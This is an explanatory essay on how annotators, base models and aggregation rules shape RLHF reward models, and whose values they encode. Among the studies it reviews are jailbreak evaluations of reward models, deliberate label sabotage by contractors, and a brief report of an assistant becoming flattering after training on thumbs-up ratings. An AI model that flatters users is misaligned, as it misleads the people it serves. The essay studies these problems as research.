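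Hern's explanation can be right only if Africans compared many of ChatGPT's answers. They may have, but OpenAI has not published who did that work. The largest groups in its survey of InstructGPT's annotators were Filipinos, Bangladeshis and Americans. Juzek and Ward cite a Time report that OpenAI used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic, but this doesn't show that Kenyans or Nigerians chose between its answers.

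The claim also requires the annotators' English to contain more of these words. Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, which samples English from many countries, and found no evidence that the 21 words were especially common in any of them. But most of the national samples contain only about a million words. If "delve" were as rare there as in the 2020 abstracts, about once in two million words, most samples would not contain it at all. The search is therefore only weak evidence against the claim.

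Finally, annotators must have preferred answers with these words. In their first experiment, Juzek and Ward showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts written by ChatGPT, one with several of the words and one without. Overall, participants had no clear preference, but when the first sentence contained "delve", they chose the version without the words about 58% of the time. By then "delve" was notorious as a sign of AI writing, which may have put people off, so we can't infer from this result what annotators would have chosen before ChatGPT was released.

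In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts. One was the base model, and the other was the Instruct version, which Meta had trained further, partly on preferences. The Instruct version used "underscore" 29 times as often as the base model and "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. Of the 32 words that earlier research had identified as overused, 28 were more common in the Instruct version's text than in the base model's.

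They then had the Instruct version write many abstracts from the same keywords, and chose 30 pairs that differed greatly in how many of these words they contained. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them from Africa. They dropped nearly half of the possible ratings, mostly because participants had failed attention checks, which left 4,039. Participants chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time, a statistically significant preference. This is the best evidence so far that people similar to those who label data for AI companies favour the vocabulary of chatbots.

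But the experiment did not test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained one of the 21 notorious words, which participants might have recognised. It also had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so it could not show whether the preference had anything to do with African English. Participants did not prefer all the words that training had made more common. When the abstract with more of these words contained "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6% of the time.

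The preference also looks too weak to explain the whole increase. A vote of 52.4 to 47.6 gives a reward gap of 0.10. At β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the preferred abstract by about 2.6, far less than the 29-fold rise of "underscore". A weaker penalty on drift could produce a larger rise, and real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. But Meta also trained the Instruct version on example answers, and has reported that most of its training data for Llama 3 came from models. Some of the vocabulary may therefore have come from other chatbots' writing rather than from annotators' choices.

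Juzek and Ward list other reasons why annotators might favour such words. Annotators tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT. Annotators who skim an unfamiliar text may also take an impressive word as a sign of quality. If so, annotators anywhere might favour these words, and the employer would share the responsibility because low pay and time pressure encourage skimming. To test this, researchers could give Nigerian and British annotators the same pairs, including some with "delve", under the same time limit, and then vary the limit.

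## The same preference labels on different base models

While some researchers have changed the annotators and kept the base model the same, others have trained different base models on the same labels. If labels were the only source of a reward model's values, these reward models should give the same answers similar scores.

The same preference labels might produce different reward models when applied to different base models, because each reward model starts as a language model. If that language model already associates "freedom" with good things, the reward model begins with the same association and keeps it unless training on the labels removes it.

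### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model's vocabulary is finite, so researchers can score every answer that consists of a single vocabulary entry. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for ten public reward models. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored each entry as the answer. The vocabularies include word fragments, emoji and scraps of code, and have about 128,000 entries in models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma 2.

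Two of the ten models came from one developer, who trained both on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the Llama-based one to "freedom". Both also gave very low scores to some words for minorities, such as "homosexuals" in the Llama-based model. The researchers suspect that the labels caused these low scores, because such words probably appear mostly in rejected answers in data about harmfulness, but they did not test this.

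A larger study by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the contrast between love and freedom was typical. They used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency, meaning the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("friends", "family"). They had the same ten reward models score 263 of these words as answers to 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, which helps distinguish a value from a general tendency to score certain words highly.

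The six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than the four Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", as it should if the scores reflect values. The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks followed a bell curve, a rank drawn from the family that ranked a type of word higher would be above one drawn from the other family about 61% of the time.

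The ten highest-scoring entries for the Llama-based models included, on average, 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so these models did not put freedom above love in general. For Gemma-based models, the figures were five and zero.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only the result for care reversed when the question asked for the worst thing instead of the best. A model that ranks authority words highly for both questions may give those words high scores whatever the question.

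These ten models also differ in more than their base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion, and their developers used different training data. In the 2025 study, two models' positions on a public leaderboard predicted the similarity of their word rankings far better than a shared base model did. After Christian and colleagues controlled for leaderboard position, the base model's contribution was small and not statistically significant by the usual standard.

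### The same difference in the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should also appear in the language models they came from. Christian and colleagues therefore measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each of 82 nouns as an answer to the same questions. Llama again favoured agency and Gemma communion.

The researchers checked two versions of each model, one trained only to predict text and one that was also instruction-tuned. Developers usually build reward models on the instruction-tuned version, which Meta or Google has already trained to behave as an assistant, partly on preferences. A bias inherited from that version could therefore come from those companies' own annotators. But the researchers found the same difference in the text-prediction versions, so at least part of it was there before the companies applied any preference labels.

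They also compared the instruction-tuned models in another way, by rearranging the formula for a trained assistant's probabilities to give the reward:

r = β × ln(trained probability / starting probability) + a constant

for any given prompt. One can put any two language models into this equation and ask what reward would turn the first into the second. The raw result is dominated by words that neither model would ever use, because a word with a probability of one in a trillion in one model and one in a billion in the other gets a huge ratio. The researchers therefore multiplied each word's log ratio by its average probability in the two models. A word that rises from 10% to 50% then scores 0.3 × ln(5), or about 0.48, while the trillionth-to-billionth word scores almost nothing.

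For the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 shared entries, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The researchers then compared every pairing of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

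### Training on identical data

The best evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and trained both on the same comparisons with identical settings. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and scored its whole vocabulary again.

On Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved versions, stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. The researchers also trained models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered. Closing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

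The labels clearly changed both reward models. In the Gemma-based model, "choice" rose in the ranking while "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model, "families" and "compromises" rose while "accuracy" fell. The two models started with opposite leanings and moved towards each other, as one would expect if labels have their own influence.

The figure of 100,000 does not apply to every model. In an exploratory test, the researchers added a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did. The gap between it and the other models remained even with the largest dataset, and on Skywork it seemed to widen. Two reward models made by other researchers, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed widely after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and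 it may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

### Who labelled the data

People supplied few of the labels in Skywork, so these results are not a straightforward test of the base model's influence against that of human annotators. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the judge for each part of the original dataset of about 82,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues used a slightly smaller, later version, so each judge's share of the labels is approximate.

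| Source of the labels | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 | 59,539 | 73% |

For nearly half of the human part, people only marked requests as harmful or harmless. Liu and colleagues then picked the preferred answer with a fixed rule that favored refusing harmful requests and complying with the rest.

Most of the labels came from a Llama-based reward model, so they may have carried Llama's leanings into the Gemma-based one. That can't fully explain the narrowing gap, because the Llama-based model also moved towards communion.

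The subject matter of the comparisons is probably more important than their number. Half of the comparisons that ArmoRM judged were about mathematics and another 14% were about coding, and these two groups make up almost half of the whole dataset. Someone who prefers a correct proof to a faulty one reveals nothing about their views on love or freedom. The gap might have closed much sooner with a few thousand comparisons of answers about how to live, while a million more about algebra might not have closed it at all. So the size of an employer's dataset doesn't show whether the labels have overridden the base model on a particular subject.

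### How far the results extend

Developers train reward models on whole paragraphs, so scoring one-word answers is an unusual way to test them. Christian and colleagues partly addressed this in the 2025 study by also searching for high-scoring answers several words long, and they found similar patterns. But none of these experiments involved training an assistant on the resulting rewards and checking whether it recommended independence to a user deciding whether to move away from her family.

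The models in the controlled training had only 2 or 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained them with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, and this may make inherited associations harder to remove. They also tracked only two dimensions of value, and it might be easier or harder for labels to override the base model on others.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They used a psychological model of polite speech to estimate how language models balance competing aims, such as being informative and being kind. They followed open models through preference training and found large shifts early on. The base model and the text it had learned from had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback dataset or training algorithm.

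### Whose survey answers the scores resemble

Before researchers examined reward models directly, they compared finished language models with opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from US surveys and compared their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained only to predict text gave answers closest to those of people with low incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people.

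The shift may reflect the annotators' influence, and Santurkar and colleagues remark that these groups resemble the annotators in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. Their education matches, but OpenAI never published the annotators' politics. The researchers don't conclude that the annotators caused the shift, because the data and annotators behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public. Human feedback also doesn't always produce this change, since AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the untuned ones.

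Most of the differences were small. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, one of OpenAI's feedback-trained models scored 0.708 for people earning at least $100,000 and 0.692 for those earning less than $30,000. More strikingly, this model often put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, such as approval of Joe Biden. Liberals disagree more than that, so the model exaggerated the typical liberal view, much as a low β turns a modest majority into near certainty.

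In *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), Elle, who also worked on the 2026 study of Llama and Gemma, tested seven open reward models on some of the same questions. She scored every answer option, converted the scores to probabilities and compared them with the survey results. The match was best for people from the American South and people with little formal education. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but ranking the groups by how well they were matched gave a similar order for each model (average correlation 0.67).

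This is almost the opposite of the educated, liberal profile of OpenAI's models, although these reward models were also trained on preference data. It looks more like the profile of models trained only to predict text, which would fit the idea that reward models inherit opinions from their base models. However, Elle did not trace the result to its source, and it may have another explanation. A reward model that scores two options almost equally will come out at about 50–50, which is closer to a group split 55 to 45 than to one split 80 to 20. Groups that are more evenly divided would then appear better represented, whatever their opinions.

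Elle also tried telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, which barely improved the match. She gathered most of her data in 2024, on models that are now old.

### A political lean from questions of fact

Preference data always leaves open the possibility that annotators' politics influenced their choices. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried to rule this out by using labels based on fact. They took four datasets covering scientific facts, statements checked against Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious truths. They paired correct statements with incorrect ones and labelled the correct one in each pair as preferred. They then trained reward models on these pairs, using three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models.

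The test for political bias used 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, written by GPT-3.5. The left-leaning statements got a higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data also leaned left.

Fulay and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the lean in the training data. Explicitly political material made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. They then checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones happened to share superficial features, such as the word "not". A simple model that used only short sequences of words reproduced the lean on the dataset of obvious truths, which GPT-4 and Gemini had generated. On the other three datasets,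 its results showed no clear relationship to the lean.

They leave the cause open. Christian and colleagues cite the result as a political bias of unknown source and propose pretraining as a source of reward model bias. Pretraining is a plausible cause here, since Pythia could have learned to associate accurate writing with left-leaning positions before reward model training. But all the truth-trained models used Pythia, so the experiment can't show whether another base model would lean the same way. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements more persuasively, in which case the test statements would account for part of the measured lean.

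On some topics, the left-leaning statement may be closer to the evidence. The ordinary reward models showed a strong preference for left-leaning statements on climate, a topic on which a model trained for accuracy might reasonably score one side higher. The truth-trained models showed a strong preference for left-leaning statements on labour unions, a topic on which the dispute is mostly about values. On taxation, both kinds of model scored right-leaning statements higher. Whatever the explanation, these models acquired a political lean without labels expressing political preferences or instructions for annotators to favour the left.

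### Two histories of the same assistant

The base model can affect an assistant twice, because it supplies the starting probabilities and can also bias the reward model. Suppose a base model gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40%. The annotators are evenly divided, but the reward model scores A 0.3 higher because of a bias inherited from the base model. At β = 0.5, training multiplies A's starting odds of 1.5 by exp(0.3/0.5), so the assistant gives A 73% of the time.

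At another company, the base model gives both answers equally often and the reward model inherits no preference, but 62% of annotators prefer A. With the same β, that company's assistant also gives A 73% of the time. An outsider who tests only the finished assistants, as researchers did with Grok, can't tell which company's annotators had a preference or whether it came from a guideline.

Companies could narrow down the cause of a lean by giving the model the same test after each stage of training. A lean already present in the base model can't have come from the current annotators. If it appears only after the company fits a reward model and trains against it, the labels become a more likely cause, but scores the reward model inherited from its own base model could still have contributed. To separate the two, the company could collect two sets of labels under different guidelines and fit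 a reward model to each set on each of two base models. Christian and colleagues came close to this design, but their datasets differed in many ways besides the instructions to annotators.

Responsibility for a model's lean does not depend entirely on that experiment. Annotators have no say in which base model their labels will train, while the employer chooses or builds it. A lean inherited from the base model therefore still results from the employer's decisions, even if the guidelines never mention that lean.

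## Combining the labels of annotators who disagree

Even after an employer has settled on its annotators, guidelines and base model, the annotators may still disagree. A standard reward model gives each answer one score, so fitting it turns divided labels into a single ranking. The usual training method already includes a rule for combining the labels, though the employer may never have thought about which rule to use.

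### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell identified that rule in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. When a company pools labels anonymously, hidden context includes the annotator's identity and the instructions she received.

A reward model fitted to labels from annotators who disagree has been proved to rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is the average rate at which it beats the alternatives. If answer A beats B in 70% of comparisons and C in 50%, A's Borda count is 0.6.

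The Bradley–Terry formula uses the answers' scores to predict how often each answer should win. Training raises an answer's score if it wins more often in the labels than predicted, and lowers the score if it wins less often. The fit is best when every answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, the answer with the higher Borda count must also have the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

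The proof assumes unlimited labels, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score, so a real reward model only approximates the Borda ranking. In the common case where the hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every answer, ranking by Borda count generally gives the same order as ranking by average benefit. The two orders can differ when people want different things.

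### The same votes under three rules

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the chatbot can leave the grant out (answer A), explain it at length (B) or mention it briefly (C). The table gives invented values for how much each answer benefits each group.

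| Answer | Benefit to the 70% | Benefit to the 30% | Borda count | Average benefit | Benefit to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no mention | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B: long explanation | 0 | 10 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0 |
| C: brief mention | 0.8 | 6 | 0.50 | 2.36 | 0.8 |

A beats both alternatives with 70% of the vote, so it wins under Borda count. B has the highest average benefit because the grant matters so much to the minority. An employer who wants to protect whichever group does worse would pick C.

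A standard reward model fitted to these votes would give A a score of 0.58, C a score of 0 and B a score of −0.58. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and β is 0.5, the trained assistant leaves the grant out 71% of the time, mentions it briefly 22% of the time and explains it 7% of the time.

None of the rules is obviously right. Maximizing average benefit seems best here, but it gives the most influence to whoever has the strongest feelings, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous. Protecting the worst-off group can let a very small group outweigh everyone else. An employer that uses the standard method is choosing among these rules, even if it hasn't thought about the choice.

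It also can't use the same labels to switch to average benefit later, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. If the minority valued the three answers at 0, 0.1 and 0.06, every vote would be the same, but A would now have the highest average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings could in principle provide it, but only if one person's 10 means the same as another's.

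According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. That changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many of these votes they win. A still comes first in the example, but a win with 51% of the vote now counts as much as a win with 99%. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, majority voting weakened the effect of training on toxicity, which suggests that the discarded information can matter.

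### When the employer creates the disagreement

Annotators can also disagree because their employer asked them different questions. In the comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, about half the labels favor the more helpful response and the rest favor the more harmless one. The input to a reward model trained on all of them doesn't include which question the annotator was answering.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, they had a safe answer and a harmful one, and counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. For ordinary prompts, they measured how often each model gave the higher score to the answer that annotators had found more helpful.

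| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Full distribution, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. This could happen even if the annotators shared the same values, because the conflict was between two of Anthropic's instructions.

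The result doesn't specifically confirm the Borda theorem, because almost any compromise between the two halves would fall between 3.7% and 52.4%. A smaller experiment with artificial data tests the theorem more directly. The answers were numbers from 0 to 1, and any answer below 0.8 was worth its own value. A higher answer was worth either double its value or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. The best answer on average was therefore 1, but the learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which is highest just below 0.8.

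### Predicting a range of scores

The last two rows of the table come from the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. In the simpler version, it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap into a probability much as the sigmoid does. Fitting this formula to the labels gives a large spread to answers that some annotators love and others hate. The other version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a split into two camps.

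The spread of scores can reveal a conflict that nobody recorded. In the simpler version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. The other version gave lower figures for all three (63%, 53% and 41%), so a low percentage alone is weak evidence of a conflict, and an employer would have to compare datasets using the same version.

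The employer must then decide how to use the range. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises an answer that does very badly by some standard. This cautious scoring produced the improvement in the table. When they used the typical score instead, both versions preferred the harmful answer more often (30.5% and 32.1%) than the standard model did.

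Cautious scoring is therefore another rule for settling disagreements. In the grant example it would pick C, because the low end of C's range is 0.8, compared with 0 for A and B. The rule works well when annotators object that an answer helps someone build a weapon. But if a few annotators strongly object to any mention of evolution, it would also steer the assistant away from that subject.

### A separate reward for each group

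Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give each group of annotators its own reward model and train the assistant to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. The method doesn't require anyone to know the groups in advance:

1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts her choices.
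3. Refit each reward model on the labels of the annotators assigned to it, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Train the assistant, checking at each step which group's reward is lowest and adjusting the assistant to raise it.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training with a single reward model produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences were compatible.

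The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 prompted to simulate annotators with different preferences. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times the size of the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than random guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained assistants and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the average results for three pairs of groups.

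| Training | Win rate by the first group's preferences | Win rate by the second group's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, first group twice as large | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the most unbalanced single-reward assistant by about 12 points for the minority, without any loss for the majority. But it seems to have learned its reward models from equal groups, so the fairer comparison is with the second row, where the gain is about 4 points. Each test used only 50 prompts, so even that gain could be due to chance. The method sorted every simulated annotator into the right group after four rounds. But real people don't follow a one-line description of their preferences, and as Orlikowski and colleagues found, they differ a lot within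 groups.

Deciding which group is worst off is also a problem, because labels fix only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores would fit the labels equally well, but that group would then look content and training would favor the other group. The employer has to put the groups on a common scale, and the labels don't determine that scale. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences with less computation, describes training with *MaxMin-RLHF* as unstable when the aims compete, and as computationally demanding because it needs several reward models.

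### Juries of modelled annotators

An employer can also decide openly whose views should count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system for detecting toxic comments that predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. A developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, with four Black jurors among the 12. The system picks annotators who fit and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result, along with how often the juries disagreed.

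Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. When the team reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed 36% of the time.

A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everyone, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. A version that also used the annotators' backgrounds missed by 0.81, and the full system, which learned each person's habits as well, missed by 0.61. Most of the improvement came from learning individual habits. The standard classifier was also much worse at predicting Black annotators' ratings (an average error of 1.12) than Asian annotators' (0.83), while the full system was about equally accurate for both (0.65 and 0.62).

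Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose a jury, and could analyse 16 of the responses. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset, where 74% of the labels for a typical comment came from White annotators. Their juries changed 14% of the system's decisions. This shows that the jury's composition matters, but not that the new decisions were better, because the disagreement was about what counts as toxic.

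The developer can also vary the jury's composition by subject, for instance by reserving half the seats for women when a comment is about harassment of women. Another function finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. If replacing one juror is enough, the decision was close.

No one on such a jury has considered the comment. A person who once rated 20 comments may "vote" on thousands of others without knowing it. In Coyne's terms, the predicted vote is evidence about what she would say but gives her no authority, particularly as the developer chooses the jurors. The system also classified comments rather than training an assistant. An employer could use a jury's average as a reward, but it would have to record who gave each label and collect background information about those annotators.

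### Rewards for individual users

Some disagreements don't require giving everyone the same answer. In the grant example, the chatbot could explain the grant to students who need it and leave it out for the rest. The average benefit would then be 3.7, higher than with any single answer.

A company can't fit a separate reward model for every user, since most users give very little feedback. According to Halpern and colleagues, researchers instead learn a few reward components that all users share, such as one for brevity and one for warmth. A user's reward is a weighted sum of these components, and a handful of her choices is enough to estimate the weights.

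The main objection is that a personalised assistant may confirm what a user already believes and narrow the information she sees. If she prefers answers that agree with her politics, her weights will shift towards agreement. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 suggests that the same could happen with flattery. Halpern and colleagues report calls for limits on personalisation, but the employer would have to set those limits, so the answers would still depend on its judgement. Personal rewards also don't settle disputes about answers that affect other people. For example, a user's past choices may suggest that he would like help harassing a colleague, but the assistant still shouldn't give it.

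A company could also train a small set of reward models and weight them so that they disagree roughly as often as the annotators do. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, the reward models that prefer A should have 70% of the total weight. The assistant could then show several answers, merge them into a compromise, or pick one at random in proportion to its support, but the labels don't determine which it should do.

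### Where standard reward learning fails

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, tests voting rules against axioms, or properties a reasonable rule should have. One axiom is unanimity, which requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that standard reward learning can violate even this axiom when the reward model is too simple to fit the preferences.

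Suppose a reward model can learn only one number, which sets how much it rewards or penalises length. All the annotators agree that a 110-word answer is best, a 100-word answer is slightly worse and a 600-word answer is terrible. The best fit is a penalty on length, because the 600-word answer loses both of its comparisons by a wide margin. The model then scores the 100-word answer above the 110-word one, although every annotator prefers the 110-word one. Real reward models are far more flexible, and the proof shows only that such failures can happen, not that they are common.

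Another axiom is that adding near-copies of an answer shouldn't affect the result. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer C to B. The Borda count is 0.60 for A and 0.575 for C, so A wins. If the dataset also contains a paraphrase of B that gets the same votes, C's count rises to 0.63 and C wins, although nobody's opinion of A or C has changed. Language models produce many paraphrases of their most likely answers, so how the employer samples answers can influence the ranking before an annotator sees them. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, which requires a definition of "close".

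Halpern and colleagues also review how much average benefit an employer can lose by relying on comparisons. In the worst case, the loss grows as annotators become more consistent, because inconsistency helps reveal how strongly they prefer one option. A person who chooses A over B 55% of the time probably cares little about the difference, whereas someone who always chooses A may care a little or a great deal.

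Nash learning from human feedback, the method with the best worst-case guarantee, doesn't use scores. It trains the assistant to produce answers that annotators would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival assistant. This helps when preferences form a cycle, with a majority for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, because the assistant can give each answer some of the time. In the grant example, however, it would always choose A, which beats both alternatives, so the worst-case guarantee doesn't ensure that the method protects a minority in a particular case.

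A cheaper improvement is to get slightly more information from each annotator. With one comparison per person, a population that doesn't care about the choice looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart, provided the employer records that both came from the same person.

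### Annotators who vote strategically

All these methods assume that annotators report what they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can gain by misreporting under Borda count. In the grant example, the minority likes B best but has little chance of getting it. If its members pretend to prefer C to B, C's Borda count rises from 0.50 to 0.65. With the same β of 0.5, the assistant mentions the grant briefly 41% of the time instead of 22%. It almost never gives the long explanation, but the minority's average benefit still rises from about 2.0 to 2.6.

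In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied whether annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences when a method combines diverse preferences. They call a method strategyproof if no annotator can, and show that *MaxMin-RLHF* is not strategyproof. For another method, which maximises average benefit, they construct a case in which a single dishonest annotator makes the result almost as bad as possible. She disagrees with everyone else and reports a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

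Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one that prevents all manipulation, can produce an assistant k times worse than the best possible one. The proof uses a classic theorem about elections, roughly that a voting rule can rule out strategic voting only by letting one fixed voter decide or by limiting the choice to two fixed options. Either restriction can lead to a terrible result for nearly everyone.

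They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates from each annotator's labels how much she values each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature. Suppose five annotators want warmth levels of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. Both the mean and the median are 5. If the last annotator claims to want 30, the mean rises to 9.2 but the median stays at 5. Because the estimates may be wrong, the method considers a range of plausible medians and chooses the assistant whose worst score across that range is highest.

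The incentive to misreport shrinks as each annotator labels more comparisons, and with enough annotators and labels the method approaches the best average benefit. But the guarantee assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the assistant can adjust each feature independently, and the paper reports no experiments. One term in the error bound also grows with the number of annotators, so doubling the team requires about four times as many labels per person to keep that term constant.

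It's unclear how often annotators try this. A contractor would need strong opinions about the assistant and a rough idea of how the company combines labels, and the quality checks might catch her. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst answers wanted to make the models worse, not to steer them towards particular views. Strategic voting seems more likely if a company invites the public to decide a contested question, since organised groups would then have a reason to take part.

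### Use by commercial developers

None of the papers that propose these remedies reports that a commercial developer uses them to train an assistant. Their tests used public datasets, small models or simulated annotators. *Jury Learning* had a contributor who worked at Apple, and the 2026 survey has a co-author who works at Google Research, which shows interest but doesn't establish that either company uses the methods. Companies disclose so little about how they combine labels that some may use a version of these methods without outsiders knowing.

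## PRISM and Community Alignment: recruiting a wider range of raters

A rule for combining labels can only protect views that appear in the labels. If an employer recruits mostly young graduates, no voting rule can show what older people without degrees would have chosen. Two research projects, PRISM and Community Alignment, recruited annotators much more widely than OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2022, and recorded who gave each rating.

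### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

In PRISM, a participant typed an opening message, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for two conversations about their values, two about something controversial in their community, and two about anything they liked. They gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

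Each rating has an identification number that links it to the participant's survey profile, so researchers can fit a reward model to one group's ratings or check whose ratings produced a result. They can't do this with the comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022.

Participants mostly agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. Their scores for whether it should reflect their values varied much more and averaged 54.

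### How the choice of participants changes the winner

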